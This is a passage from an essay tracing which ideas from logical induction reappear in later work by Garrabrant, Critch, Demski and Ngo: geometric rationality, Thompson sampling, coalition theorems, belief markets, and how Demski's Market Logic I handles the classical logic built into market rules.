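It is harder to tell what Garrabrant took from logical induction, because he could use his own earlier ideas without citing them. He published his eight posts on geometric rationality in November and December 2022. In the introduction, he lists the techniques they cover as Nash bargaining, Kelly betting, Thompson sampling and, "arguably", Bayesian updating, all of which are decades older than logical induction.

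The closest match to logical induction is in *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority*, where Garrabrant describes a Bayesian as a collection of bettors whose currency is the reasoner's trust in them. The traders in a logical inductor also bet inside a single mind, but they may have no probabilities, whereas Garrabrant's bettors have probabilities and follow the Kelly rule.

*The Least Controversial Application of Geometric Rationality* allows hypotheses to be more like traders, with views on only some questions. Suppose we draw a hypothesis at random according to its weight, and then draw an outcome from that hypothesis. The merged belief maximizes the geometric expectation of the probability it gives to that outcome. If every hypothesis covers every outcome, the merged belief is just the linear pool, even though the rule uses a geometric average.

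The rule can give strange results when the hypotheses are incomplete. Suppose a ball is red, green or blue. One hypothesis specifies only a 60% probability of green, and another specifies only a 40% probability of red. The merged belief matches both, so it gives blue a probability of zero, although neither hypothesis specifies a probability for blue. When a commenter asked where this confidence came from, Garrabrant agreed that the zeros are "pretty bad", but he thinks a possibility should get probability only if some hypothesis or group of hypotheses requires it. Traders in a logical inductor can specialize in the same way, but he doesn't mention logical induction in the post.

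He doesn't mention it in *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation* either, although the post is about a problem he had raised in 2017, that an agent built around a logical inductor could take $5 instead of $10 forever unless it sometimes explored. In the 2022 version, an agent wrongly believes that wolves will eat it if it takes a certain action. If it always maximizes expected reward, it never tests this belief. Exploring at a fixed rate would correct the belief, but would also make the agent take bad actions forever.

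Exploring less and less often may not work. Suppose a false hypothesis predicts wolves only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the agent explores on day n with probability 1/n. The agent then has about a 29% chance of exploring on none of those days.

Thompson sampling avoids this. Each day, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to the hypotheses' current probabilities and takes the action it recommends, so the agent explores only when its hypotheses disagree. Each time it takes a wrong action, the hypotheses that favoured that action lose probability, on average, relative to the true one. Garrabrant sketches a proof that the agent's chance of taking the best action approaches 100%. The proof assumes the true hypothesis has a nonzero probability from the start, whereas a logical inductor doesn't need a trader who knows the truth.

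This guarantee, like those of logical induction, concerns only the long run. One commenter imagines a six-digit lock, where a correct guess is worth 10, a wrong guess 1, and not guessing 9. Thompson sampling guesses every time until it finds the combination, because under each hypothesis about what the combination is, the best action is to enter it.

Garrabrant also came to think that Dutch books don't show that a rational agent needs a utility function. In *Local Memes Against Geometric Rationality*, he writes that the only argument he knows for the independence axiom assumes that preferences respect Bayesian updating, and he thinks a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging refutes this assumption. In one version, someone tosses a coin and asks you for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they pay you $10,000 only if they predict that you would have paid after tails. Before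 the toss, being someone who pays is worth $4,950 on average. But once you have seen tails and updated, you lose $100 by paying and gain nothing. His argument doesn't conflict with logical induction, which uses bookmakers to test beliefs rather than preferences.

### Critch, Demski and Ngo

Critch, who also co-wrote *Logical Induction*, published his theorem on coalitions a year later. Its proof uses Bayes' rule and the geometry of possible agreements, with no market or traders. Demski later interpreted the coalition's members as betting their influence, after Garrabrant suggested to him that "nice" agents would do so.

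Demski is the most explicit about what he borrowed. He wrote *The Bayesian Tyrant* to explain how logical induction differs from Bayesian reasoning. *Market Logic I*, his model from late 2025, starts from "Garrabrant Induction", another name for logical induction, and "modifies a proposal by Sam Eisenstat". Eisenstat had earlier solved the simple version of the $5 and $10 problem. Demski also draws on the philosopher Brian Skyrms for the idea that the goods in such a market can be anything, not only sentences.

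Ngo draws on a wider range of sources. He says he modeled his belief market on logical induction, and credits Garrabrant's geometric rationality as a major influence on his early theory of coalitions. His later model of actions as beliefs draws on Demski's FixDT. But his preferred voting rule comes from moral philosophy, and the Hayek machine already auctioned control of an agent in the 1990s. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo writes that "the principles of agency are scale-free", meaning they apply to groups of any size, so he also looks for evidence in economics, sociology and politics. His theorems with Lee and Kondor combine active inference with logarithmic pooling, an older method from statistics.

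The idea of a divided mind is older than all of these theories. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the computer scientist Marvin Minsky described intelligence as the product of many small processes, none of them intelligent on its own. The psychiatrist George Ainslie described a person as a set of competing interests that bargain with each other over time. In his theory, the value of a reward rises steeply as it gets closer. Suppose we divide the reward's size by one plus the delay in days. Today, $100 in 15 days is worth 6.25 and $60 in 10 days is worth 5.45, so the person prefers the $100. On day 10, the $60 is worth 60 and the $100 about 17, so the person now prefers the $60. Wentworth's negotiating subagents are more like Ainslie's interests than like traders in a logical inductor. He presented his committee as a theoretical basis for an idea that people already had.

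### Which parts survived?

The universality theorem keeps every part of logical induction, because it is about logical inductors themselves. The table compares the other models. An earlier example of an idea isn't necessarily where Garrabrant and colleagues got it.

| Part of logical induction | Later models that use something similar | Earlier examples |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth as earned credibility | *Market Logic I*; Ngo's model with money; Garrabrant's bettors, with trust as money; Critch's coalition, with influence as money | Kelly markets; the Hayek machine |
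| Non-exploitation as the standard of rationality | Wentworth's veto committee, which is safe from money pumps | Dutch books and money pumps |
| Traders without coherent beliefs | *Market Logic I*; Ngo's model with money | The Hayek machine |
| Limits on computation | Ngo's model with money, where traders pay for it | The Hayek machine, which taxes it |
| New traders over time | *Market Logic I*; Ngo's model with money | The Hayek machine |
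| Fixed-point prices | *Market Logic I* | Economic theories of market equilibrium |
| Convergence theorems | None for the market models; Thompson sampling has a separate guarantee | Results on learning in Kelly markets |

The most popular part of these theories, giving more power to whoever predicts best, probably didn't come from logical induction. In the 2016 algorithm, unlike in a Kelly market, a trader that makes money doesn't automatically gain influence. Models that include this idea are therefore closer to the older economics.

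Most of the later models also drop the problem that logical induction was meant to solve, which is how to reason with limited computing power. The members of Wentworth's committee, Critch's coalition, and Lee and colleagues' pools all face no limits on computation. Even Demski doesn't define a computable version of his new market. He only assumes that every strategy in some suitably rich class eventually appears.

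Demski's *Market Logic I* makes the fixed-point method more flexible. A trader in a logical inductor can't suddenly switch from buying to selling when the price reaches 50 cents. *Market Logic I* uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which allows the switch as long as the trader will accept any order in between when the price is exactly 50 cents. Economists were already using this theorem in the 1950s to prove that markets have equilibrium prices. Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer also published a forecasting method in 2005, eleven years before logical induction, that sets probabilities so that a bettor can't gain.

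In Demski's market, the buyers' and sellers' orders also balance, whereas in the original algorithm nobody took the other side of the trading firm's trades. Suppose a share costs 50 cents and Alice buys one with her 50 cents. Bob shorts a share, meaning he sells one he doesn't own. He receives 50 cents, adds 50 cents of his own, and holds the full dollar in case the price rises to $1. If the price rises to 75 cents, Alice gains 25 cents and Bob loses 25 cents, so the market-maker who handled both trades neither gains nor loses.

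### Classical logic in the rules

A logical inductor's prices obey the laws of probability in the limit. *Market Logic I* points out that this result depends on classical logic as well as on trading. Garrabrant and colleagues built classical logic into the market's rules by valuing a trader's shares only in worlds that respect the usual meanings of "and", "or" and "not".

An earlier draft of logical induction used explicit trading rules to get the same effect. For example, a trader with a share of A and a share of "not A" could exchange the pair for $1. If A cost 40 cents and "not A" cost 50 cents, a trader could buy both and make 10 cents without risk. Such trades push the two prices towards a total of $1 only because the market-maker has agreed to pay $1 for the pair.

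Some of these trades would not be safe under a different logic. One trader in *Logical Induction* profits from any gap between the prices of a sentence A and its double negation, "not not A". Intuitionistic logic accepts a claim only if there is a way to prove it, so "not not A" may not imply A, although A still implies "not not A". The trader could then profit safely only when A cost more than "not not A".

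Demski reports that Eisenstat has privately worked out a version of logical induction based on intuitionistic logic. In this version, the prices of a sentence and its negation don't have to add up to $1. The prices behave like ordinary probabilities if we condition on the law of excluded middle, which says that either A or "not A" is true. Demski therefore thinks the original theory gives no reason to prefer classical logic or classical probability. He calls them "baked-in assumptions, not conditions which emerge naturally from beautiful math".

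He then asks what logic a market would produce if its rules didn't assume one. He starts from the idea that one good implies another if it is always safe to exchange the first for the second. For example, anyone with a ticket that pays $1 if tomorrow is rainy after a cloudy morning can safely swap it for one that pays $1 if tomorrow is rainy, because the second ticket pays whenever the first does.

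Shorting serves as negation. If A costs 40 cents, a short sale of A plus the dollar held as collateral is worth 60 cents. This matches the rule for "not" in Łukasiewicz logic, where sentences can be partly true. If A is true to degree 0.4, "not A" is true to degree 0.6. But a common version of "or" in that logic takes the higher of the two degrees, so "A or not A" is true only to degree 0.6, whereas in classical logic it is always fully true.

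The new market also doesn't need a separate source of evidence like the deductive process. Demski allows an outside authority to fix a good's price permanently, but notes that a rich enough trader could do the same by opposing every order that would move the price. The rich trader in Garrabrant's $5 and $10 example kept a false price in place in much the same way. A fixed price alone therefore doesn't show whether the good's value has been established or a rich trader is keeping the price wrong.

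Demski still assumes a maximum price of $1 for every good, to guarantee that fixed points exist, and requires short sellers to hold enough money to cover the worst case. The match with Łukasiewicz negation depends on both rules. He presents the model as a quick sketch whose mathematics may need correcting, and he doesn't prove that its prices converge.
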